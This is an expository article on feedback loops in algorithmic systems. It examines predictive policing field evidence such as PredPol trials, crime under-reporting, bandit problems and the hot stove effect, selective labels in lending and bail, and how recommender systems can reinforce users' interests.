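The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst each drew up a map with twenty boxes, and officers received one of the two maps at random. They were asked to patrol the boxes whenever they had time and did not know that there were two kinds of map. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when officers received the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they received the analyst's.

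The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ detectably between algorithm days and analyst days. The p-value was 0.70, so differences at least this large would arise by chance 70 per cent of the time if the choice of map made no difference. The total number of arrests in each division did not change significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests nearly doubled:

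| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days than analyst days, and the table uses the adjusted figures from Brantingham and colleagues. Total arrests in the boxes rose from 169 to 326, while crimes there rose from 1,699 to 3,672. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was better at finding places with a lot of crime and that officers there made no more arrests per crime than before. In Foothill, officers made significantly fewer arrests per crime.

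Adjusting for crime would hide one version of the loop. If officers in a box logged offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and arrested some of the offenders, arrests and recorded crimes would both rise and the ratio between them might not change. Both maps existed every day, so a more direct test could compare arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had that map with arrests in its boxes on days when they had the analyst's map. The places would be equally prone to crime, and only the patrols would differ. Brantingham and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear whether patrols created the extra arrests or merely went to places where arrests were already common.

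The trial could not have detected a loop that builds up over time. Its algorithm used crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so an arrest for drug possession in one of the boxes would not have affected later predictions. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated within the same division, so anything officers recorded on an algorithm day was available to the analyst the next morning. If patrols had gradually distorted the records, the distortion would have affected both kinds of map, and comparing them could have shown no difference. The longest of the three experiments also lasted only 239 days.

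The authors also had a stake in the result. The Markup describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders, and Akpinar and colleagues call its authors researchers affiliated with the company. A manuscript dated June 2018 acknowledges research grants and the police department's help but discloses no connection to PredPol. Random assignment makes such a comparison hard to skew, so the figures should be taken seriously, but the authors chose which comparisons to publish. They draw fairly cautious conclusions, saying that the trial cannot show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with, and that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department trains the software on arrests or on offences that leave officers a lot of discretion.

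### Whether officers go, and what they record

The loop also depends on officers following the predictions in routine use. The Markup asked the departments in its investigation for PredPol's logs of when officers visited each box. Almost all refused or said they no longer had access. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a few days of logs. These show officers responding to less than 2 per cent of the predictions, though the department may not have logged every visit. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers had spent less than a minute at most predicted locations and more than an hour at some. Officials in several cities told The Markup that officers often drove to a box and did their paperwork there.

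An officer who spends half an hour on paperwork in a predicted hot spot may deter crime there but will seldom discover any. In a randomised trial in Pittsburgh, described by Akpinar and colleagues, police made only four arrests during about 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots. Serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in the temporary hot spots and by 24 per cent in the long-standing ones. Patrols like these would add hardly any arrests to the data behind the next predictions, and if they prevented crimes that would otherwise have been reported, they would lower later predictions for that place. However, a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that patrols reduced crime, so they cannot be relied on to have this effect.

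The Markup examined arrest records from 11 departments that used PredPol and found that arrests in an area were about as frequent on days when the software predicted crime there as on days when it did not. This suggests that the predictions had little effect on daily police work. It is weak evidence against the feedback loop, though, because patrols can create records other than arrests and most of the departments did not disclose where their officers had been.

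Police in Elgin, Illinois, made 121 arrests between January 2018 and October 2020 at Buena Vista, a complex of 111 low-income homes. Many were for domestic abuse, but some were for minor offences such as trespassing by people whom the complex had banned. The department's deputy chief told The Markup that these incidents went into PredPol along with emergency calls. The software produced 2,900 predictions for Buena Vista over 29 months, compared with 154 for a mainly white area about four miles away. But the deputy chief also said that officers spent so much time at Buena Vista because of two police programmes there, not because of the predictions. If he was right, there was no feedback loop, because the predictions did not affect the police activity that fed into them.

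The Elgin case also contradicts part of PredPol's defence. The company's chief executive said that it relies on crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves". Experts and police officers told The Markup that departments set up an automatic feed of incidents reported by both officers and the public, and that each department chooses which types of crime to predict. Each department therefore decided how much its installation depended on its own patrols, and departments seldom made these decisions public.

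### Victims' reports as an outside check

If most crime records come from victims' reports, the records may provide the independent data that a degenerate loop lacks. Unequal reporting can skew these records even without a loop, as in the urn model. Policing may also change how often victims report crimes, which would make their reports part of the loop.

Akpinar and colleagues studied unequal reporting in Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, between 13 and 33 per cent of victims reported the crime, depending on the district. The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district equalled its reporting rate. They trained a model similar to PredPol on the remaining crimes. Every day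 for 189 days, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares in the city where it predicted the most crime. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times.

Usaquén had the city's highest rate of victimisation, 18 per cent, but its lowest rate of reporting. The model gave it only 20.4 per cent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims went to the police, got 126.1 per cent. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where the reporting rate was 15 per cent, needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy before the model selected it. A simple moving average produced similar disparities, so the problem came from the reports rather than the aftershock formula. When Akpinar and colleagues trained the same models on all crimes, including unreported ones, the models selected about the right number of hot spots in every district.

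It is hard to predict whom unequal crime reporting would harm in a different city, because findings on who reports less are inconsistent. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics, which The Markup cites, has repeatedly found that white victims of violent crime are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, and that people earning $50,000 or more report crimes 12 per cent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. If patrols followed those reports, more would go to poorer and less white neighbourhoods. In Britain, however, MacDonald found in 2002 that unemployed people, people on low incomes and most non-white groups were less likely than others to report crime. Research on poor neighbourhoods is also inconsistent. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study that linked disadvantage to reporting for simple assaults but not for robbery or aggravated assault. Local surveys could show who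 reports less in a given city, but few surveys are large enough. The American survey covers about 95,000 households, and its only published figures are national ones and totals for urban, suburban and rural areas.

This amounts to feedback only if reporting responds to policing, and there is some evidence that it does. Using data from 26 large American cities, the economist Steven Levitt found in 1998 that a 10 per cent increase in police officers per resident went with a 1.54 per cent increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Police can also reduce the number of reports. Akpinar and colleagues mention documented cases in which officers discouraged victims from filing complaints in order to keep the figures for serious crime down. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* explains that a crime reaches the software only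 if somebody reports it and the police then decide to record it.

A feedback loop that worked only through Levitt's effect would be weak. Suppose the effect held between neighbourhoods and a police force allocated patrols in proportion to the latest reports. If two areas had equal crime but one started with twice as many patrols, that area would produce about 11 per cent more reports than the other. It would then have about 11 per cent more patrols in the next round and about 2 per cent more in the round after that. If one area really had 56.7 per cent of the crime, as in the Oakland example, it would end up with about 58 per cent of the patrols.

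Victims' reports can therefore prevent a runaway even if policing affects them. In this simple model, they do so as long as a 1 per cent increase in patrols raises reports by less than 1 per cent. Discovered crime does not meet this condition in the urn, because doubling visits doubles records. Levitt's figure describes whole cities and one type of crime, so reports in a particular neighbourhood could respond more strongly. Even if reports respond only weakly, the distortion that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá would remain, because victims in Usaquén would still report less than victims in Kennedy.

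### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Most studies of PredPol compare it with patrols that match the true distribution of crime, which no police force has ever achieved. The usual alternative to PredPol is hot spots policing, where analysts map recent crimes and send officers where those crimes are most concentrated. In their 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot spots policing based on the one-month and longer-term density maps already described. They ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which covered every combination of 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

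On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six settings, it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime, and in six it also spread officers most evenly across neighbourhoods.

But PredPol's patrols became less even over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. PredPol's lead in accuracy also shrank. On the first day it detected the most crime in four of the settings, but by the last day the longer map was ahead in six. A city might well choose PredPol after testing the systems for a few months, and might come to prefer the plain map after running them for years, though the simulation does not establish that it would. Semsar and colleagues stopped after 300 days because a longer run would have made it harder to separate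 feedback from real shifts in crime.

Whether patrols drifted towards Black or white neighbourhoods depended on the crime data that PredPol used. With only aggravated assaults, they tended to move towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, they moved towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and the places that PredPol over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mainly white. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. A feedback loop amplifies whatever pattern of recorded crime it starts with, and in Oakland's drug records that pattern was racial. A department could therefore have either the loop or the disparity that Lum and Isaac found without the other.

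### The record of deployed systems

The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo found PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server and analysed those for 38 American agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. About 10 per cent of neighbourhoods had no predictions. Across all neighbourhoods, the relationship was weak. The median correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of residents was 0.16, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, and for the white share it was −0.26.

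In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, the most-targeted neighbourhoods also had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction. This would be expected if predictions follow existing police activity, but also if those neighbourhoods had more crime or their residents reported more of it. The company told The Markup that its software mirrors reported crime rates and so directs police to the people most at risk.

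Distinguishing between these explanations requires data over time. If there were a loop, predictions would become concentrated in fewer places over the years, by more than changes in where crime occurs could explain. The Markup's analysis does not test for this because it added up each neighbourhood's predictions over the whole period. However, The Markup published its data, which includes nearly three years of dated predictions, so someone could check whether they became more concentrated. They would still need an independent measure of crime to rule out changes in crime as the cause.

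None of this field evidence documents a runaway feedback loop over several years in a deployed system. Semsar and colleagues write that few studies have examined how bias develops over time in real deployments. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders acknowledged in a 2018 paper that place-based prediction can focus on areas that already receive police attention and so lead to more arrests and more predictions there. In the same paper, they estimated that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. This estimate does not show that the disparity would have grown.

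The chance to observe PredPol over a long period may have passed. By the end of January 2021, 20 of The Markup's 38 jurisdictions had stopped using the software, including Los Angeles, which stopped in April 2020. Thirteen agencies responded to The Markup's findings, and most said they no longer used it. Many of the departments that had stopped said they could no longer retrieve the logs of where their officers had gone. Baltimore is the clearest case of more recent use of predictive policing. Semsar and colleagues (2026) report that law enforcement there has used such tools since about 2018, without first evaluating how they might behave in the city over the long term. A full list of current users would be hard to compile because agencies do not always disclose these systems. The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, refused to confirm that it used PredPol even though The Markup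 had its predictions, and local activists in at least six cities had not known that their police were using it.

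## Errors that persist because the system stops looking

Dividing incidents by visits gives a police force roughly correct crime rates for the areas its officers keep visiting. But if the force always went where the rate looked highest, it could stop patrolling an area after a few quiet visits, and its estimate for that area would never change again. The video service stopped recommending film B in the same way.

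### Dropping the better option

The standard model of this problem is the *two-armed bandit*, a gambling machine with two levers that pay off at different rates. Suppose a player knows that lever A pays off half the time but doesn't know that lever B pays off 60 per cent of the time. The player tries B a fixed number of times, stays with it if it paid off at least half the time, and otherwise switches to A permanently.

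With a single trial, the player abandons B if the first pull fails, which happens 40 per cent of the time. With five trials, the player abandons B after no wins (1 per cent), one win (8 per cent) or two wins (23 per cent), a total of 32 per cent.

| Trials of B | Chance that B's average ends below one half | Chance of ever dropping B if the player keeps comparing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
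| 5 | 32% | 53% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% |
| 20 | 13% | 29% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The steep fall between five and ten trials is partly due to ties, which keep B as an option. Ties are possible only with an even number of trials.

The last column is for a player who keeps comparing B's average with one half after every later pull, as a system that retrains continually would. These repeated comparisons create many more chances for a bad run to count against B. If B's wins exceed its losses by d, the probability that the losses ever overtake the wins is (0.4/0.6)^(d+1), which is 44 per cent for a lead of one and 13 per cent for a lead of four.

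An estimate can be too low without doing lasting damage. If the player thinks B pays off 55 per cent of the time, B still looks better than A, so the player keeps pulling it and the estimate improves. The player gets locked into A only if the estimate for B falls below A's true rate.

### Which errors survive

If B really pays off only 40 per cent of the time, there is a 17 per cent chance, the same as before, that its average will be above one half after ten pulls. The player then stays with B, and the extra pulls bring the average down. If B starts with six wins and four losses, its losses overtake its wins after another 15 pulls on average. The player gives up a tenth of a payoff on each of those pulls, or 1.5 payoffs in total. A player who abandons a B that pays off 60 per cent of the time also gives up a tenth of a payoff per pull, but this continues indefinitely and comes to 100 payoffs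 over 1,000 pulls.

A greedy chooser therefore tests and corrects its overestimates, while its underestimates persist. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Someone burned by a stove may avoid all stoves and never find out that most of them are cold. *The Hot Stove Effect*, a 2023 book chapter, gives the example of people returning to restaurants they liked and rarely retrying ones they didn't.

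Denrell and March show that the effect works against novel and risky options in particular. A novel option has had few trials, and the table shows how unreliable results from few trials are. A risky lever that pays six units 10 per cent of the time averages 0.6 units per pull, the same as B at 60 per cent. After ten pulls, however, there is a 35 per cent chance that the risky lever has paid nothing, about twice the chance that B's average is below one half. Organisations may thus seem afraid of risk or change only because they learned from experience that ended too early.

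According to Denrell and March, slower learning, less precise learning and poorer memory all weaken the bias because they make the learner less quick to repeat whatever worked. They also make the learner stay longer with options that really are bad. The bias does not require the learner to drop an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an option less often when it looks worse, as a recommender might show a film to fewer people without removing it.

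With raw counts, as in the urn, overestimates persist instead, because a visit can add to an area's count but never lower it. Dividing the count by the number of visits lets further visits bring an overrated area's rate down. But if a department always patrols the areas with the highest estimated rates, it can stop visiting an underrated area and never correct that estimate.

### Planning ahead does not guarantee learning

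A less short-sighted player would pull B a few more times to learn more about it, but even this may not be enough. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the bandit to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, explain his finding that a seller choosing from a finite set of prices may never learn the truth about demand, even under the policy that is best in the long run. The result assumes that the seller discounts the future, valuing money next year less than money today.

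A small calculation shows why stopping can be the best policy. Suppose lever A pays off 50 per cent of the time, and the player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B pays off 60 per cent of the time and a 90 per cent chance that it pays off 30 per cent of the time. Pulling B once instead of A loses 0.17 payoffs on average. Suppose also that each payoff is worth 90 per cent as much as one a round earlier, so that all future rounds together are worth nine present ones. If B is better, discovering this would gain the player at most 0.1 payoffs a round, or 0.9 in total. Because the chance that B is better is only 10 per cent, the information is worth at most 0.09 payoffs. The player should therefore never pull B again, even though there is a 10 per cent chance that B is the better lever. If the player discounts by only 1 per cent a round, the maximum rises to 0.99 and another pull may well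 be worthwhile.

Learning can also stop while data keep coming in. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 on the first curve and 1.33 on the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a purchase probability of one half. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds and maximises expected revenue from the next customer, the best price is exactly 1. Every customer still produces a record, but coverage is zero because neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either curve. The seller therefore never changes the belief or the price, and loses 8 per cent of the attainable revenue if the first curve is correct and 6 per cent if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who looks only one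 customer ahead can also reach this position from other starting beliefs.

### Refused loans and detained defendants

Lending and bail decisions have the structure of a bandit problem in which one lever, refusal, gives no information. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) models a lender that gains one point for a repaid loan, loses one for a default, and gets nothing for a refusal. The lender should therefore accept anyone who is more likely than not to repay. If it keeps wrongly refusing one kind of applicant, it misses a small expected gain each time, and the total loss grows without limit as more of them apply. The lock-in affects everyone whose application resembles those the model has learned to refuse.

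*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term for this kind of missing data and used bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. If a model trained on such data overestimates a group's risk and judges follow it, the group stays in detention and the court gets no data that could correct the estimate. Valdrighi and colleagues mention medical testing, where doctors make a final diagnosis only for patients they send for the test. A model that selects patients for testing can go on underestimating a risk, because doctors don't test the patients it rates as low-risk.

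Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a new model would do better. D'Amour describes facing this problem while consulting for a microlender whose human loan officers had made all the decisions. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject applicants the officers had approved, but there were no records for applicants the officers had rejected whom the model would have approved.

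Suppose the officers approved 60 of 100 applicants and the model would approve 70, 55 of whom the officers also approved. If five of those 55 defaulted, the model's default rate could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if the 15 applicants the officers refused would all have repaid, to 29 per cent, if none would have. The officers may also have refused some applicants because of things they noticed in person but didn't record. Those applicants can be worse risks than approved ones with identical paperwork, so using the approved applicants to estimate the missing outcomes may mislead.

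The uncertainty shrinks if different loan officers approve different people. D'Amour explains a 2025 result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compare an untested model with two human-run systems in a randomised trial. Combining outcomes from a cautious group of officers and a lenient one gives tighter limits on the model's performance than comparing it with either group alone, because the groups lend to different applicants. Outcomes are still missing for some applicants whom the model would approve but both groups rejected.

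D'Amour also notes that bad loans mainly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mainly hurt the applicant. As in the bandit with discounting, a lender may have good business reasons to leave wrongful refusals uncorrected.

### When patrols cap the count

An estimate can stay too low even if officers visit an area every day. In one model by Elzayn and colleagues, each officer catches one offender until none are left, so v officers in a district with c offenders make min(v, c) arrests.

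Suppose a district has eight offenders on an average day and the police force sends three officers. They make three arrests almost every day, for an average of 2.98. If the force uses arrests as its measure of crime and sends as many officers as it expects offenders, it will send three again tomorrow, and nothing in its records would ever lead it to send a fourth.

The same records do contain the answer for somebody who knows that three was the maximum. If daily offences follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, an average of eight implies fewer than three offenders on 1.4 per cent of days. The rare days on which an officer has nobody to arrest therefore reveal the average. The algorithm that Elzayn and colleagues designed uses this information in a daily cycle:

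1. It finds the average for each district that makes the past arrests most likely, given how many officers were there.
2. It calculates which allocation would catch the most offenders, subject to a limit α on how much an offender's chance of being caught may differ between districts.
3. If that allocation leaves a district with no officers, it repeats the previous day's allocation instead.

Without the algorithm's last step, a district with no officers would produce no data, and its estimate could stay wrong. The algorithm is otherwise greedy, always choosing the best allocation under its current estimates. Elzayn and colleagues prove that without knowing the form of the distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a fair result unless, on enough days, it sends each district officers equal in number to at least half its population. This is because two districts can look identical on ordinary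 days and differ only on rare days with a great many offenders. Three officers cannot tell the districts apart on those days. Few police forces could meet this requirement in a large district.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the algorithm with crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016. The city averaged 564 incidents a day, with 43.5 in one district and 11.35 in another, and the Poisson distribution fitted the daily counts well. In a simulation with 500 officers and a limit of five percentage points, the allocation settled close to the best fair one well before the end of the 2,000 days. The estimated averages were still too low in every district at that point, but their correlation with the true averages was 0.9975, so the officers still went to roughly the right places.

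In this setting, a force could police more fairly with little loss of arrests. With 50 officers, it could keep differences in the chance of being caught within ten percentage points without losing any arrests, and with 400, within four points.

The simulation used reported crime as its measure of actual crime, so it could not reveal errors caused by unequal reporting. Every simulated officer also had perfect aim, and patrols had no effect on crime.

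### When greedy choice learns anyway

A greedy chooser stays locked in to one option only if the other looks worse in every case that comes up. Cases often differ, so an option that looks worse for one person looks better for the next. The chooser then gathers data on both options without deliberately exploring.

Suppose a clinic has two treatments, A and B, and two equally common types of patient, coded x = +1 and x = −1. Each treatment has a different unknown β, and its benefit to a patient is βx. If the clinic thinks A has the larger β, it gives A to type +1 and B to type −1. If it thinks B has the larger β, it does the opposite. Either way, each treatment goes to half the patients, so the clinic keeps getting new data to update both estimates.

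Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, turn this into a general condition called *covariate diversity*. For every direction u,

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

X is the vector of a case's features, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures the spread of the cases in the direction where they are least spread out. The condition requires the cases on each side of any plane through the origin to vary in every direction. With two options, each option then gets at least λ₀/x_max² of the cases, whatever the current estimates are, where x_max is the greatest possible length of X. In the clinic, λ₀ is one half and x_max is 1, which gives the half share found above.

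Bastani and colleagues prove that, under this condition and some standard assumptions, the greedy chooser's total loss, compared with someone who knew the right answers from the start, grows only logarithmically with the number of cases. No method can make it grow more slowly. Going from a thousand cases to a million roughly doubles this loss, while the loss from a permanent lock-in grows a thousandfold.

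Kannan and colleagues (2018) reach a similar conclusion under harsher assumptions in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*. An adversary chooses the features of each case to make learning as hard as possible, and random noise then shifts them slightly. With that noise, the greedy chooser's average loss shrinks towards zero, although the guarantee weakens as the noise gets smaller. If the options share one set of unknown weights, data about any option improve the estimates for all of them, but if each option has its own weights, the chooser may need some initial data about each.

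As empirical support, Bastani and colleagues also cite a 2018 comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public data sets from fields such as medicine and language. The greedy method had lower losses than a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400 of the data sets.

The condition fails easily, though. Suppose the benefit of a treatment in the clinic is α + βx, where α is the same for every patient. If the clinic badly underestimates α for treatment B, B looks worse for both types of patient and nobody gets it. The features now include a constant, so a plane can have all the cases on one side. The two-lever example is the extreme case, where the constant is the only feature. Greedy choice can still succeed when the features include a constant, but only if patients differ enough for the underrated treatment to look best for some of them.

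The guarantee also fails when there is a third option. If A looks best for type +1 and B looks best for type −1, the system never tries a treatment C that looks mediocre for both, even if C is the best choice for one of them. For more than two options, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability. Since an organisation often can't tell in advance whether its cases vary enough, they designed a method that starts greedily and explores only if the data suggest that greedy choice is failing.

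Variety does not help if the model has the wrong form. Valdrighi and colleagues use artificial loan applicants of two types, much like the clinic's patients. Their model has one parameter, and more data about the accepted type make its predictions for the refused type worse.

Patrol areas meet the condition poorly because the same areas come up every day, each has its own crime rate, and a visit to one reveals little about another. Lenders meet it better because applicants differ and a single model covers them all, but lenders must assume that the pattern among the people they accept also holds among those they refuse. A recommender's users vary widely, but a new film with a low estimated appeal to all of them is in the same position as lever B after a bad trial.

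## When recommendations change what users want

In the film example, the video service misjudged film B, but B's appeal to viewers never changed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a loop in which what the recommender shows a user changes the user's tastes, even if it knows them perfectly.

Jiang and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles, which public debate often treats as the same thing. In an *echo chamber*, repeated exposure to an item or category strengthens a user's interest in it or aversion to it. In a *filter bubble*, the system serves only a limited selection of content, whatever effect this has on the user. Somebody who buys the same newspaper every day could be in an echo chamber without any recommender. If a system shows the same five channels every day to a person whose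 tastes never change, that person is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber.

### Interest as a random walk

Jiang and colleagues describe a user's interest in item a at time t by a number, μ_t(a). It is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not, and it has no upper or lower limit. The total change since the start is the distance

‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = √( Σ_a (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² )

The interests are *weakly degenerate* if this distance is certain to exceed any given bound at some point, even if it later shrinks again. They are *strongly degenerate* if, for any given bound, the distance eventually stays above it. "Degenerate" here describes a person's interests, not narrowing coverage or errors in the system's data.

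To study the echo chamber alone, Jiang and colleagues take the recommender out and show the user one item over and over. Each showing moves the interest by a partly random step:

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t)

Here ξ_t is a fresh random number, and F(μ, 0) is the probability that a step from μ is zero or downward. The theorem on weak degeneracy requires F to be continuous there. It also requires a level μ° such that an interest at or above μ° always has some chance of rising further (F(μ, 0) < 1), and an interest at or below μ° always has some chance of falling further (F(μ, 0) > 0). Under these conditions, |μ_t| is certain to exceed any given bound at some time.

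Strong degeneracy needs two more conditions. No step may be larger than some constant c, and once the interest is far enough from zero, the average step must move it further from zero by more than some ε > 0. The interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ with certainty.

Suppose a person wanders at random along a road, with a wind that blows away from the middle. Eventually, a run of steps in one direction will carry the walker out of any given stretch. Beyond a certain distance, the wind makes it more likely than not that the walker will never come back. A walker who does come back will leave again and face the same odds, so the chance of returning ten times is below one in a thousand.

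Without a steady push away from zero, an interest can be weakly degenerate and still stay moderate in practice. Suppose each showing shrinks an interest by a tenth and then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shrinking always pulls the interest back towards zero, but it still meets the conditions for weak degeneracy because a big enough run of noise can carry it past any limit. It goes beyond ±10 on about one step in 77,000, and beyond ±20 too rarely to expect in a user's lifetime. Only strong degeneracy matches what people usually mean by a taste running to extremes.

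A version without randomness shows what decides between the two outcomes. Let each showing change the interest by

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) μ_t + b

The interest stays put at μ̄ = −b/k, and after t showings it is μ̄ + (μ_0 − μ̄)(1 + k)^t. With k = 0.1 and b = −0.05, the resting point is 0.5. Two users who start just above and just below it end up far apart, while reversing both signs brings a user back to the same resting point:

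| Showings | k = 0.1, start at 0.6 | k = 0.1, start at 0.4 | k = −0.1, start at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 1.58 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 12.2 | −11.2 | 0.50 |

The model produces exponential growth for any positive k and no growth for any k between −2 and 0. (Below −2, each showing overshoots the resting point by more than the last.) Its prediction therefore depends on whether liking something makes a person like it more the next time.

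### Five recommenders, one user

Jiang and colleagues then added a recommender. Their simulated user faced 100 items, with starting interests drawn at random between −1 and 1. At each of 5,000 steps the system served five items, and the user clicked on each with probability σ(μ), the logistic function of the interest. A click raised the interest in that item by δ and a pass lowered it by δ, where each item had its own fixed δ between −0.01 and 0.01. They ran the simulation 30 times with each of five recommenders:

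- The *oracle* knows the user's current interests and serves the five highest.
- The *optimal oracle* knows δ and serves the five items with the largest values.
- *Thompson sampling* keeps a Beta distribution for each item's click rate, based on its clicks and passes so far. It draws one number from each distribution and serves the five highest draws, so an item with little data sometimes gets a chance.
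- *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, adds to each item's observed click rate a bonus that is larger the less often the system has served it. At step 5,000, an item with a 40 per cent click rate over 100 showings scores 0.91, slightly ahead of an item with an 80 per cent rate over 2,500 showings. UCB also serves every new item before repeating any.
- The *random* recommender ignores the user.

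The user's interests changed fastest under the optimal oracle, by a wide margin, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling and UCB. They changed slowest under random serving. With every recommender except the random one, the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

The order mostly reflects how often a favoured item appears. An item with δ = 0.01 and a starting interest of 0.5 gets clicks 62 per cent of the time, so each showing raises the interest by about 0.0024 on average. This average increase grows as clicks become more frequent, and after about 430 showings the interest reaches 3 and the click rate 95 per cent. A system that serves the item at every step gets there in about 430 steps, while random serving, which shows it at one step in twenty, needs about 8,500, longer than the whole simulation. To the platform, the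 rising click rate would look like an improvement in the recommender.

In this set-up, the interest goes to plus or minus infinity for only about half of the items, not for every item as Jiang and colleagues write. The average change in interest per showing is δ(2σ(μ) − 1), which points away from zero if δ is positive and towards zero if δ is negative. With δ = −0.005, the interest settles around zero and typically stays within 0.07 of it. Items with negative δ are only weakly degenerate. They behave like a song the user tires of, and a good recommender soon stops serving them.

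### Accuracy, exploration and new items

Accurate prediction speeds the drift because the system shows users what they already like, they click on it, and clicking increases their interest further. Better information therefore makes this problem worse, whereas better information about neglected cases was the remedy in the earlier sections.

Exploration slows the drift by showing some items outside the favourites, but it also helps the system find the items whose appeal grows fastest. Suppose item X starts at an interest of 0.9 with δ = 0.001, and item Y starts at 0.5 with δ = 0.01. If X and four similar items fill the list, the oracle never shows Y. With a little random noise in its scores, it will occasionally show Y, and if the user responds well, Y can overtake X and stay on top. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to the oracle's scores, small amounts sped up the drift, and only larger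 amounts slowed it again. Exploration is useful when the user's tastes are fixed, because it helps the system escape a greedy lock-in, but in this model it leads the system towards the most habit-forming items.

Even random serving only delays the outcome as long as the catalogue is finite, because some item then appears infinitely often. To hold every item to a fixed number of showings, the system needs a steady supply of new ones. If it serves five items per step and caps each at 100 showings, it uses up one item every 20 steps, so the pool has to grow at least in proportion to time. (With slower growth, every item could still appear only finitely often, but the largest number of showings would rise without limit.)

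New items help only if the system shows them. Jiang and colleagues ran simulations of 10,000 steps in which the pool started at 100 items and grew either with the square root of time, to 600, or linearly, to about 50,000. The slower growth was enough to halt the drift under random serving and nearly enough under UCB. Under Thompson sampling, only the faster growth halted it. Neither rate halted it under the two oracles, which kept serving their top-ranked items.

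### Loosening the assumptions

Jiang and colleagues show that the theorems, which assume interests without limits, carry over to interests confined to an interval if one stretches the interval into an infinite line, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. But the stretching changes the meaning of "extreme". On the μ scale, a rise in the chance of a click from 50 to 99 per cent is about as large as a rise from 99 to 99.99 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. A user could therefore keep degenerating for ever in the formal sense after their behaviour had stopped changing noticeably.

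The lack of any other influence on the user matters more. Suppose friends, work and other media pull an interest 5 per cent of the way back to its resting point every day, and each showing pushes it 10 per cent further out. With one showing a day the interest still grows, since 1.1 × 0.95 is 1.045. With one every two days it shrinks, since 1.1 × 0.95² is 0.993. Reducing showings below some frequency therefore prevents the drift instead of only delaying it. Boredom also works against drift. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) cites evidence that users quickly tire of very similar content, which amounts to a negative k.

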